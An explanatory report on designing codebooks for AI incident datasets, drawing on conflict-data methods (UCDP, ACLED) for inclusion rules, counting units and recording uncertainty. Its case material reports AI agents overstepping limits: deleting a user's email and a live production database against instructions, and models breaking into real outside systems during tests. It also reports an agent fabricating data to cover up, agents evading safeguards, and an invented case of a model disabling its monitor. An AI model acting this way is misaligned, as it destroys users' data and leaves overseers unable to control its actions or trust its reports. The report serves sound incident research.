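# Building reliable codebooks for datasets of AI incidents and deployment failures

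## How incident datasets are made and what a codebook does

An AI incident dataset is a table in which each row records one occurrence where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, such as a robotaxi driving into a flooded road, a court filing with invented citations, or a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call. It is a kind of event dataset, which researchers of war and protest have been building for decades. The people who build these datasets rarely witness what they record, so they work from reports, which include articles, posts, court filings and official notices. They turn reports into rows by following a codebook, a set of written rules for which occurrences to include and how to fill in each field. An occurrence as recorded in a row is called an incident, and several reports may describe the same one.

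Other people then count the rows. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50 percent year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Such counts depend partly on what AI systems do and partly on what journalists, editors and search software do, and much of the difficulty with incident data lies in telling the two apart.

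### From one inbox to a count

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an AI agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks using a person's computer and accounts. Yue had told it to check with her before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it to shut it down. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did.

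Before the deletion, Yue had run the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). Those weeks have no rows in any incident dataset because nothing went wrong in them. But anyone who wants to know how often such agents fail needs to count them as part of the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened.

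Someone then has to notice the failure. Yue was watching, but if the agent had deleted three old messages overnight, she might never have known. A person who does find mail missing may well blame a spam filter. Companies' automatic monitoring does not solve this problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. That figure covers only the incidents that a person or a monitor detected.

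Next, someone has to tell the public. Yue posted about the episode on X on February 23, with screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). By early March the post had close to 10 million views (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The same problem would probably have drawn less attention if it had happened to an accountant rather than a safety director. This is an example of source bias, the tendency of sources to report some kinds of occurrence more than others, or to describe them wrongly. Some accounts of the episode also got details wrong. Yue wrote of watching the agent race through "deleting your inbox", but Goldman wrote that her agents had deleted the entire inbox. The following week, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford told the audience that this had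 happened to Meta's head of safety, overstating Yue's position.

Dataset makers have to find a report before they can use it, and two found reports of the same incident by different routes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor called AIM whose software scans the news continuously. Its entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), is dated February 23. Human editors write the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIID entry has the same date, but an editor created it only on June 18, 115 days later, and attached a single article from Business Insider. Anyone who counted AIID's February incidents at the end of May would have missed it.

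A coder, the person or program that reads reports and fills in the fields, now has to decide what happened. According to the OECD's machine-written summary, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. In the AI Incident Database's (AIID) *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" them. Taken together with the press accounts, these records leave it unclear whether none, some or all of the emails were lost. This matters because the OECD reserves the word "incident" for harm that took place, whereas AIID also includes near harm, an occurrence that could readily have caused harm but was stopped by something outside the system (here, a person running to a computer).

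A codebook is meant to settle such choices the same way each time. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the current codebook for AIID, appeared in October 2026, after the editor had made this row. Under its inclusion rule, which determines whether an occurrence enters the database, the editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without that system, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. Other rules govern the fields. For the date, the editor uses the day of the event if a source establishes it, then the day harm first occurred, then further fallbacks ending with the publication date of the main report. In Yue's case the recorded date is the day she posted, though the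 deletion may have happened somewhat earlier.

The last step is counting the published entries, and one incident may be counted twice. AIM has a second entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), dated five days after the first. It combines OpenClaw's deletion of users' emails and hard-drive data with an unrelated security flaw that let malicious websites take over people's agents. The entry doesn't name Yue, but one of the attached articles describes emails disappearing until someone urgently intervened, which is very likely her case. Her incident therefore counts once in AIID and probably twice in AIM.

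### The datasets

Conflict researchers have been building incident datasets for longer than AI researchers have. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden publishes the UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset (UCDP GED), in which each row records an act of organized violence that killed at least one person at a stated place and time. Full-time coders build it from newswires, the BBC's monitoring of local media, and reports by aid groups, international bodies and others. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) documents version 26.1, which covers 1989 to 2025 and has several hundred thousand rows.

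ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an independent nonprofit, covers more kinds of events. Its researchers record battles with no minimum number of deaths, as well as riots and peaceful protests of three or more people. According to its codebook, they read sources in over 75 languages and publish new data every week. The dataset contains millions of events. The Global Terrorism Database, from the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, contains records of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks since 1970, which its staff took mostly from press reports.

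GDELT and ICEWS use software instead of human coders to extract who did what to whom from news text. Kalev Leetaru's GDELT covers news around the world, updates every fifteen minutes and has hundreds of millions of records. Lockheed Martin built ICEWS, which began as a forecasting project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its public files contain millions of events from 1995 to 2023. Sociologists, by contrast, compile protest catalogues by reading newspapers themselves. The best known, Dynamics of Collective Action, has some 23,000 protest events that The New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995.

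AI incident datasets are younger and mostly smaller. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, is the AI Incident Database's steward. Its editors work from public reports that they find or that readers submit, and by January 2026 they had gathered more than 5,000 of them, according to a fundraising post by the AI Incident Database. The incident numbers have since passed 1,780, as an entry in AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* shows. (Editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates, so the number of live rows may be lower.)

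AIM is the AI counterpart of GDELT. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it takes its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The OECD appears to have changed the method in November 2024, since its *Event Registry data* covers only the earlier procedure. A trend line across that month would therefore combine counts made by two methods. The OECD's regularly updated results page (OECD, 2025) listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026, nearly ten times AIID's figure. Part of the gap comes from hazards, which have not yet harmed anyone, and the rest from how each project finds and groups its reports.

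Three smaller projects come up later in this report. The AIAAIC Repository, founded in 2019 by the communications adviser Charlie Pownall, takes public submissions and also covers controversies and events that have only the potential to cause harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's incidents by type of cause and risk, so it lacks any incident that AIID's editors missed. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* finds that systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches users' posts on X for AI systems that seem to have acted against their users' or developers' wishes.

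### Reliability and validity

The data coders enter should be reliable and valid. A field is reliable if another coder, or the same coder a month later, would fill it in the same way. Researchers usually check this by measuring intercoder agreement, the extent to which coders working independently on the same material record the same thing. A field is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

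Coders can easily agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a codebook has a yes/no field for agents that disregarded an instruction, meant to identify agents that had the instruction available and acted against it. The rule is to enter "yes" whenever a report describes an agent as ignoring its user. Two coders read ten such reports about deleted files and enter "yes" every time, so their agreement is perfect. The logs are then released, and in six of the ten cases the instruction had dropped out of the agent's memory before it deleted anything, as Yue thinks happened with her agent. Both coders followed the rule, but those six entries are wrong because the rule captured how journalists write about agents.

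Agreement still matters, because the coding can't be valid without it. If the two coders give different answers for three of the ten reports, at least one of them is wrong each time, so at least three of their twenty answers are wrong. Agreement rules out these errors, but not errors that both coders make. UCDP's coders meet at least weekly to resolve inconsistencies and run over 50 automatic tests on the data. Högbladh still warns that they know the coding procedure better than the geography of each conflict, so they can misread a vague word like "zone" in a report. People with the same training may well misread it in the same way.

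Whether a dataset is valid also depends on how it is used. Högbladh says UCDP GED is meant for comparison across places and years, not for the most complete picture of any single conflict. Atherton and McGregor describe AIID as a map of documented events and public claims, and say it is weakest when people treat it as a census. They warn against using its counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

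### What a count is made of

The reason for that warning fits in one line:

**recorded count = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × recording probability + false entries**

Exposure might be measured in conversations, agent tasks or miles driven. Exposure times the failure rate gives the number of failures that occurred. The recording probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the dataset, and it is the product of the probabilities of passing each step in the chain. If people notice half of all failures, make one in ten of those public, the dataset's makers find half of the public ones, and coders include 80 percent of what they find, the recording probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2 percent. Doubling any of the first three rates would double the recording probability. False entries are duplicates, rows that should have failed the inclusion rule, and reports of events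 that never happened.

Now let use of AI agents double while the failure rate halves and recording triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (agent tasks) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Actual failures | 400 | 400 |
| Recording probability | 5% | 15% |
| Recorded count, with no false entries | 20 | 60 |

The count triples (2 × ½ × 3 = 3), even though the agents fail half as often per task and the total number of failures is unchanged. A headline about a threefold rise in AI failures would be wrong about both the rate and the total. False entries can make the recorded increase larger or smaller. Ten in each year would reduce it to 2.3 times, from 30 to 70, while twenty in the second year alone would make it fourfold, from 20 to 80.

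The growth that Booth reported can be read the same way. If recording held steady and false entries were few, a 50 percent rise in incidents would mean that the failure rate rose by a quarter if AI use grew 20 percent a year, but fell by a quarter if use doubled each year. The OECD notes on AIM's results page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison allows for newsrooms' growing interest in AI, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

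The rate at which incidents are recorded varies, and sometimes one editor is enough to change it. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new incident IDs in AIID for August to October 2025. The next three quarters brought 108, 109 and 148, according to Atherton's roundups of February, May and August 2026. During the last of these quarters, Atherton came across reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press to see what the database had missed. At least fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Atherton cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and should not be used to measure how often harm occurred. Backfilling also changes the counts for earlier years. One of the 148 entries is dated January 2020, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents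 and controversies* (2025) includes a note that AIID's figures for earlier years keep changing.

Treating recording probability as a single number can also mislead, because it differs enormously between kinds of failure. Suppose a dataset records 90 percent of serious robotaxi crashes and 1 percent of wrongly deleted files. In a year with 100 crashes and 900 deletions, it records 99 failures. If the next year brings 50 crashes and 5,000 deletions, it records 95. The recorded total has dropped slightly while actual failures have risen about fivefold, even though the chance of recording either kind never changed. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each kind of failure, which requires a codebook that sorts failures so that those within each kind are about equally likely to be recorded.

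## Deciding what counts as an incident, and as one incident

Before anyone can sort failures by kind, coders need rules for which occurrences to include and how to divide them into incidents. Both rules affect the number of rows in the dataset. A month of fighting or a faulty software update, for example, can reasonably count as one incident or as dozens. Conflict researchers have disagreed about both rules for years. They have also compared the results of different rules for the same countries, which helps show how much the choice matters.

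### Two rules for the same wars

For an incident to enter UCDP GED, an organized actor must have used armed force against another organized actor or against civilians, directly causing at least one death at a specific place and on a specific date. Högbladh defines arms as any material means, including sticks, stones, fire and water, and an organized actor as a government or a group that has announced a name for itself. Nameless groups count only when they fight each other in a connected series of clashes. Coders enter a low, a best and a high estimate of the deaths, and a single death in any of the three is enough. They can enter a whole province as the place or a whole month as the date when the reports are no more precise, as long as they add a code for how vague the entry is.

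UCDP also includes events between a pair of opponents, which it calls a dyad, only if violence between the two killed at least 25 people in some calendar year. Once a dyad has met that threshold, its events from quieter years are included too. The Ugandan government and the rebel group UNRF II, for example, passed 25 deaths only in 1997. The earliest versions of the dataset had only that year's events for the pair, while later versions also have those of 1996 and 1998. Whether a killing is included can therefore depend on what the same two sides did in another year. Oddly, the threshold also means that a country with 25 deaths in fighting between the government and one rebel group has an armed conflict, while a country with 40 deaths split evenly between the government's fights with two rebel groups does not.

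ACLED's researchers use a much broader rule. They count force used by any group if the group's aims are political or the violence has clear political consequences. The attackers don't have to kill anyone, and researchers can record them as an unidentified armed group. The dataset also includes violence that was prevented, such as a bomb that police defused or a missile that air defences shot down. These events are the closest equivalent in conflict data to near harm. ACLED classes them as "strategic developments", separate from battles and riots, and warns users that this category can't be compared across countries in the way the others can.

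In 2012 Eck, in *In Data We Trust?*, compared the violent events in the two datasets for Africa from 1997 to 2010. ACLED had about three times as many, but the ratio varied wildly between countries:

| | ACLED | UCDP GED |
|---|---|---|
| All of Africa | 34,742 | 11,418 |
| Zimbabwe | 3,399 | 40 |
| Sierra Leone | 1,012 | 5 |
| South Africa | 859 | 13 |
| Algeria | 798 | 2,371 |
| Republic of the Congo | 21 | 177 |

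UCDP's definition excludes events that involve unidentified parties, which accounts for most of the gap between its count and ACLED's in South Africa. Without those events, ACLED's count falls from 859 to 92, and most of the remaining 92 either caused no deaths or were of a kind that UCDP leaves out, such as protesters killing police. The choice of rule also changes the mix of violence recorded. Attacks on civilians make up nearly half of ACLED's events but only a quarter of UCDP's, probably because so many of the attackers are unknown.

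Algeria is an exception. ACLED had a third as many events there as UCDP, although its broader rule should have given it at least as many if both teams had read the same reports without error. Eck checked the Algerian data for 1997 and found mistakes in 52 percent of ACLED's events and 5 percent of UCDP's. (For Burundi in 2000, the figures were 25 and 2 percent.) But most of these mistakes were wrong places or overly precise location codes, which don't change a count. A likelier explanation is that UCDP's coders had found more reports about Algeria, which suggests that a difference in searching can matter more than a large difference in inclusion rules.

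A broad rule also lets in strange cases. Eck found that ACLED had classified as violence against civilians a raid in which rebels shot and killed 17 cows on a livestock farm near Bujumbura. ACLED had no written definition of an event at the time, though it has one now.

ACLED's researchers argue for a broad definition because violence changes form and a fixed definition misses the new kinds. More than half of the political violence events they recorded for 2021 had no reported deaths. For the Philippines in 2020, they recorded almost 1,300 events, many of them killings of drug suspects by vigilantes with links to the security forces, while UCDP recorded 157. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP counted 28. UCDP's total for Mexico was roughly 18,700 deaths, more than twice ACLED's, but it classed hardly any of the dead as civilians.

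Neither side is neutral. Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) say the last figures come from a comparison in which ACLED's researchers compared their own dataset with three others, and Eck worked in the Uppsala department that runs UCDP. Öberg (2025), UCDP's director, objected that the comparison started from a false premise, because UCDP isn't trying to measure political violence in ACLED's very broad sense. That seems right, and a narrow count can be accurate, but someone who looks up only UCDP's number to learn how dangerous Mexico is for civilians will be badly misinformed. Readers of a headline about AI incidents are in the same position if nobody tells them which rule produced the count.

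### What AIID and the OECD let in

AIID's editors use a rule closer to ACLED's. The harm has to matter but doesn't have to be severe, and the editors record allegations without ruling on them, so a claim in a pending lawsuit can be enough. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or a narrowly avoided collision may all qualify. The editors leave out ordinary inconveniences, such as an afternoon-long chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints, unless the outage had a documented consequence, such as an interruption to emergency care.

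The hardest of the guide's five questions is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The test works well when a company leaks staff data from an AI project through badly set access permissions. The project was about AI, but AI had nothing to do with the leak, so the case is excluded.

The test works less well on fraud. Scammers phoned grandparents and posed as grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, and an editor with one news story has little to go on when judging whether a particular victim would have paid a caller with a less convincing voice. AIID includes such scams, but an editor who applied the same test strictly might exclude many of them. Since about half of reported incidents involve generated video, voice or images, this could greatly change the number of incidents counted.

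To count as near harm, an event must have been kept from causing harm by an outside factor, and a safeguard built into the system usually doesn't qualify. The editors record near harm when a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

This depends on where the system ends, though, and the guide elsewhere allows an AI system to include human operators and workflows. A company whose staff approve each of an agent's payments could argue that the approval step is part of the system, so a payment they reject is not an incident. If a company has no such step and its bank happens to catch the error, the error is recorded as an incident. The rule suits an archive of harm but is awkward for studying alignment failures. If an agent works around its instructions until an automatic monitor blocks it, researchers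 would very much want to count that, but in most cases AIID's editors would leave it out.

The OECD instead defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. This category includes near harms as well as many events that never came close to harming anyone.

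The table runs five invented cases through AIID's rules for harm and near harm and the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard.

| Invented case | AIID: harm | AIID: near harm | OECD: incident | OECD: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's coding agent deletes two days of orders, and there is no backup | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An agent tries to pay a supplier's money into the wrong account, and a bank clerk stops it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
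| An agent tries the same thing, and a payment limit in its own software blocks it | No | Usually no | No | Yes |
| In a sealed laboratory test, a model switches off the program that monitors it | No | No | No | Probably |
| A hospital gathers patient records to train a model, and strangers download them from an unprotected folder | No | No | Arguably | No |

AIID's editors would enter two of the five cases. Under the OECD's definitions, one could go in as an incident and three as hazards, and the hospital's records would be a second incident if a coder accepted them. The two payment cases differ only in what stopped the payment, which changes whether AIID would enter them but not how the OECD would classify them. AIID's causal test excludes the hospital's records because no AI component exposed them. The OECD's definition covers the development of AI systems and indirect harm, so a coder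 could defend either including or excluding the records.

In practice the label may also depend on how a journalist worded the story. In late March 2026, news sites reported on a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that had collected nearly 700 cases of AI chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) groups fifteen articles about the study, with the software's reasons for labelling each one. The software labelled fourteen of them "incident", for reasons such as the deletion of emails without permission. It labelled the other, from The Cool Down, "hazard" on the ground that the article reported no direct harm.

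### When a test harms outsiders

AI developers' own tests are a hard case for these rules. AIID's editors presume that a failure doesn't count as an incident if it stays inside testing, and they treat thought experiments, benchmark errors and harmless security demonstrations the same way. But Atherton and McGregor let an editor set this presumption aside when a source documents a concrete event that meets the criteria for cause and harm.

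Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

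All four should pass AIID's test, since unauthorized access to someone else's system is a harm and the failure extended beyond testing. They should also pass the OECD's, because its definition covers development as well as use. Neither rule requires customers to have been using the model.

It is harder to say whether these were deployment failures. No customer had given the models a task, and the people running the tests had misdescribed the situation to the models and misconfigured the network, so one could reasonably call the episodes laboratory accidents. It would also be a mistake to include them in a failure rate for customers' agents, because that rate is calculated over customers' tasks, and these failures happened during tests.

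But the owners of the outside systems hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and it made no difference to them whether the model that broke in was on sale. AIID's guide defines the deployer as whoever operated the system in the real-world setting, and Anthropic fits that definition from the moment the connection was open. The misconfiguration also explains only part of what happened, because Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned: they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

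It makes sense to include such cases and record the setting in a separate field, with values such as test, internal use and public release. Inclusion then depends on who suffered the harm, and anyone who wants a failure rate for released products can filter out the tests. A failure rate for the tests would need its own measure of exposure, such as the number of test runs, which usually only the developer knows.

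If the testers had sealed the network properly, the same models could have taken the same steps against simulated targets, and AIID's editors would probably not have recorded an incident. A count of test incidents that harm outsiders therefore depends on both how models behave and how well developers isolate their tests. If developers isolated their tests better, the count would fall even if the models behaved just as recklessly as before.

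### Where one event ends

Anthropic counted four incidents, but someone studying causes might count only one if a single misconfiguration lay behind them all. Conflict researchers face this counting problem in almost every report they read and have written detailed rules for it.

ACLED's researchers define events narrowly, giving each one day, one place and usually one pair of main actors. If fighting in an area lasts from March 1 to March 5 and sources report violence on each day, ACLED records five events. To avoid double counting, the researchers merge what the same two sides do in the same place on the same day. A ground battle with artillery fire counts as one battle, and a peaceful protest that turns violent counts as one riot. But if militants have a shootout with police and then kidnap civilians in the same town that day, ACLED records two events because the targets were different.

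UCDP's coders also prefer single incidents, but their sources often give only totals. A government might announce that 29 people have died in six days of clashes along a front line. Högbladh has coders enter this as one row with the lower of two codes for "event clarity", which means the source has combined several incidents and the coder can't separate them.

Suppose another report describes one of those clashes, in which five people died. That clash gets its own row, and the coders subtract its deaths from the summary row, which leaves 24. The subtraction occasionally produces inconsistent figures, such as a high estimate below the best estimate. But it keeps the same deaths from being counted twice, and users who want only individual incidents can drop the summary rows.

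When a report gives one death toll for several locations, UCDP's software creates an event for each and divides the deaths as evenly as whole numbers allow. If there are three locations and only two deaths, the coders enter a single event for the smallest area that contains all three. ACLED's researchers divide totals across days in the same way, so 12 deaths over three days become four a day. They don't accept nationwide totals for violence. If a source mentions 1,000 deaths "across the country", they investigate until they can enter more specific events.

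These choices have a large effect on counts. Eck gives the example of a news report that fighting took place in a region over the past three weeks. ACLED would code it as 21 events, one for each day, and UCDP would code it as one. Some of the threefold gap between the two datasets in Africa must therefore come from how each project divided events rather than which events it included, and Eck's totals can't separate the two effects. ACLED's current codebook is stricter and allows rows only for days on which a source specifically reports activity, so a three-month protest doesn't automatically become 90 events.

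AIID defines an incident more loosely. A second article about the same event goes into the existing incident as another report, and so does a later lawsuit or recall. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, AIID still counts one incident. A new event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms can become a "variant" of the known incident instead of a new one. Atherton and McGregor let editors keep repeated events separate when merging them would hide distinct people, places or institutional responses.

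Variants can seriously affect a trend line because the more often a failure repeats, the less each repetition may add to the incident count. If the same agent deletes a hundred people's files in the same way, the hundredth case might add nothing. The variant test also depends on what counts as the same system. If one Claude model had carried out all four of Anthropic's intrusions, an editor could fold the last three into the first, whereas intrusions by different models would count as four related incidents.

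A coordinated influence campaign can be one incident, and a single episode within it can be recorded as another if someone has documented it independently and a separate record would help people searching the database. The editors link the two records, but anyone who adds up rows will count the episode twice. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post or target. Their test of whether a separate record is useful for retrieval is sensible for an archive, but it is a poor basis for counting because editors can change their minds about what is useful from one year to the next.

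### A study as a single incident

AIM goes to the opposite extreme from ACLED and counts the study with nearly 700 cases, which the fifteen articles covered, as one incident. AIM's entries are clusters of articles, so its unit is in effect the news story, and the study was one story. The OECD's definition allows this because an incident can be a "series of events".

The Loss of Control Observatory reported more than 300 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or otherwise acted harmfully, nearly double the number for June. The OECD's AIM also recorded that report as one incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Two rows therefore represent about a thousand reported cases. AIM would very likely still have had one row if there had been 30 cases in July and some newspapers had covered them,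 so its monthly count doesn't reflect the near doubling.

Eck made a similar complaint about ACLED, which counted the massacre of over 8,000 people at Srebrenica as one event, the same as a sniper's killing in Sarajevo. ACLED's codebook now has a field for deaths, which lets users weight events by size. The OECD entry for the study has fields for the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but gives the number of cases only in the summary text.

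Under AIID's rules, the number of incidents the study adds depends on whether readers can trace its individual cases. If it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases, editors file it as an issue, AIID's term for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event, and it adds no incidents. If the cases can be traced, each becomes a candidate for its own row, though many would fail the harm test or turn out to be variants. The same study could therefore add no incidents to AIID, one to AIM and nearly 700 to a dataset that entered every case.

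Some of the study's cases may already be in AIM. The study drew on incidents such as the deletion of emails without permission, which happened to Summer Yue, and AIM probably already has two entries for that episode. Following UCDP's treatment of totals, coders could give the study a summary row, mark it as an aggregate, enter the number of cases and the months they cover, and subtract any case that already has its own row. If AIM had separate entries for 12 of 700 cases, the summary row would represent the other 688. This only works if the study's list of cases is published and detailed enough to match against existing entries.

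### One fault and forty users

An invented example shows how much the unit of counting can change a trend. A software company releases a faulty update to an agent that tidies shared folders, and in one morning the agent deletes the files of 40 people at three companies.

This can correctly be counted as one incident, three, or 40, depending on the unit. It is one if the unit is the fault, which is how an engineer who wants to know how often updates go wrong would count it. It is three if the unit is an affected organization, and an AIID editor might count it that way if each company had its own documented losses and its own response. It is 40 if the unit is a person who lost files.

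Now suppose that in the next year the agent has four separate faults, each of which hits five people at a single company.

| Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | 4 | Four times as many |
| Companies affected | 3 | 4 | Up by a third |
| People affected | 40 | 20 | Down by half |

The number of incidents has quadrupled or halved depending on the unit, even though the reports and records are the same. A rate also needs a denominator that matches the unit. For faults, this can be the number of updates, and for people affected, the number of users. Dividing faults by users would make the agent look safer every time it gained users, even if each update were as likely to go wrong as before.

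Small units have another drawback, which is that they make the data look more precise than they are. If 40 people had lost files independently of one another, the standard error of the count would be about the square root of 40, or roughly 6. But they all lost files to the same fault. When faults arrive at random and each hits a batch of people, an estimate of the standard error comes from squaring the size of each batch, adding the squares and taking the square root:

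- Year 1: √(40²) = 40
- Year 2: √(5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 10

The margin of error in the first year is as large as the count, so the fall from 40 to 20 could easily be due to chance. Someone who treated every row as independent would have calculated that the fall was more than two and a half standard errors and reported a real improvement.

Conflict datasets deal with this by keeping the small unit and adding identifiers for the larger ones. UCDP GED gives every event its own number, along with numbers for the pair of opponents and the conflict it belongs to, so users can total events at either level. ACLED's researchers leave it to users to group events into wars and campaigns. The same approach would suit AI incidents, with a row for each affected organization, a field for the number of people, and an identifier for the underlying fault. Users can always combine these rows, but they can't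 split a row that covers a whole study unless the details are recorded elsewhere.

The fault identifier would often be the hardest part to fill in. Armed groups tend to claim their attacks, or their enemies blame them, but the three companies in the example might each tell a local reporter only that an AI tool had deleted their files. Until the software company publishes the cause, an editor with those three reports can't tell whether they describe one fault or three.

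## Recording what the AI system did, and why

Reports of an AI incident may agree on what the system did without showing why. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had put a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A coder can record that much from the press. But an alignment failure is one that neither misuse nor lack of ability explains, so to apply that label the coder also has to know what people intended and rule out both alternatives.

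A deletion like this one could have at least four causes, and each would take different evidence to establish:

- The agent misread the instruction, for example by taking a freeze on code to leave the data open to changes. The exact wording would help here.
- The agent lacked an ability, such as telling a live database from a test copy. A coder would need the commands it ran and the output it got back.
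- Someone planted text in a file or web page that told the agent to wipe the data. Finding this out requires a record of everything the model read.
- The agent pursued a goal nobody had set, such as making a test pass by removing the records that made it fail. Its working notes might show this, or repeated trials with the same set-up.

Only the last is clearly an alignment failure. Planted text is misuse. A misreading may come from the model's lack of ability, if the instruction was plain, or from the user's poor wording, if it was vague. All four would produce much the same headline. UCDP's coders have an easier job in this respect because they can record a death without knowing why anyone fired, though they may struggle to establish how many people died in a clash.

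Two public records of the Replit case differ on intent. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". In the AI Incident Database, the intent field for the same event is "Unintentional". Both could be right, because deleting the data and fabricating replacements were separate acts, and the first may have been accidental and the second deliberate. A row with a single intent field can't record a different intent for each act.

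The agent's own statements don't establish what caused the deletion. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent had written, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." A language model writes such sentences in response to the conversation so far, which by then included Lemkin's questions about the deletion, so the apparent confession may have little to do with whatever produced the earlier command. A coder should record it as something the system wrote and leave the cause open.

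### How UCDP's coders record doubt

Conflict coders also work from weak evidence, so UCDP has them record low, best, and high estimates of deaths. The low estimate is the most conservative in the sources, and the best is the most reliable. The high estimate is the highest they consider reliable, which excludes claims that seem unreasonable. They then divide the best estimate among the two sides, civilians, and "unknown", which covers people nobody could establish were fighters or civilians.

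Suppose an army announces that it killed 12 rebels near a town. A hospital worker counts seven bodies, two of them children, and can't say who the others were. A coder who trusts the hospital worker more, but finds the army's number believable, would enter 7 as both the low and the best estimate and 12 as the high one. The coder would record the two children as civilians and the other five as unknown, because the army's claim alone isn't enough to code them as rebels.

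The same coder would enter a 2 for place precision, because the clash happened within 25 kilometres of a known point, and a 3 for date precision, because the sources give only the week. Högbladh's date codes run from 1 (an exact day) to 5 (a span of more than a month). The place codes run from 1 (an exact location) to 6 (only the country is known), but 7 is for international waters and airspace, so averaging the codes would be a mistake. Another field records the original informant, such as "police", "eyewitnesses" or "rebel spokesman". If ten newspapers repeat one army press release, this field shows that they all share one informant.

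These codes can be wrong too. For practical reasons, UCDP's coders have assumed that an entry with one location and the same start and end date describes a single, clearly identified event, though some of the older dates are less exact than they look. The dataset also uses January 1, 1753 as a placeholder when the date of a source is missing, and leaving those rows in would badly distort the average delay between events and reports.

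UCDP takes some account of motive. It counts armed force only when a side uses arms to promote its position in the conflict, and it focuses on planned political campaigns rather than spontaneous violence. But its coders go by outward signs, such as a group's announced name, so they don't have to guess what a commander was thinking. People who code AI failures could use similar markers. They could record whether the relevant instruction was still in the agent's working memory when it acted, and whether the agent tried again after someone refused it permission. Coders can check both in a log, though neither would prove a motive.

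### What coders have to judge in the AI taxonomies

Existing schemes for classifying AI incidents differ a good deal in how much they leave to inference. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a harm classification framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy has fields for entity, intent and timing.

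Two newer collections focus on agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected these cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

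| Scheme | Close to observation | Needs inference | How coders can show doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Injury, financial loss, damage | Whether the harm would have happened without the AI's behaviour | Separate levels for harm that occurred and harm that might have |
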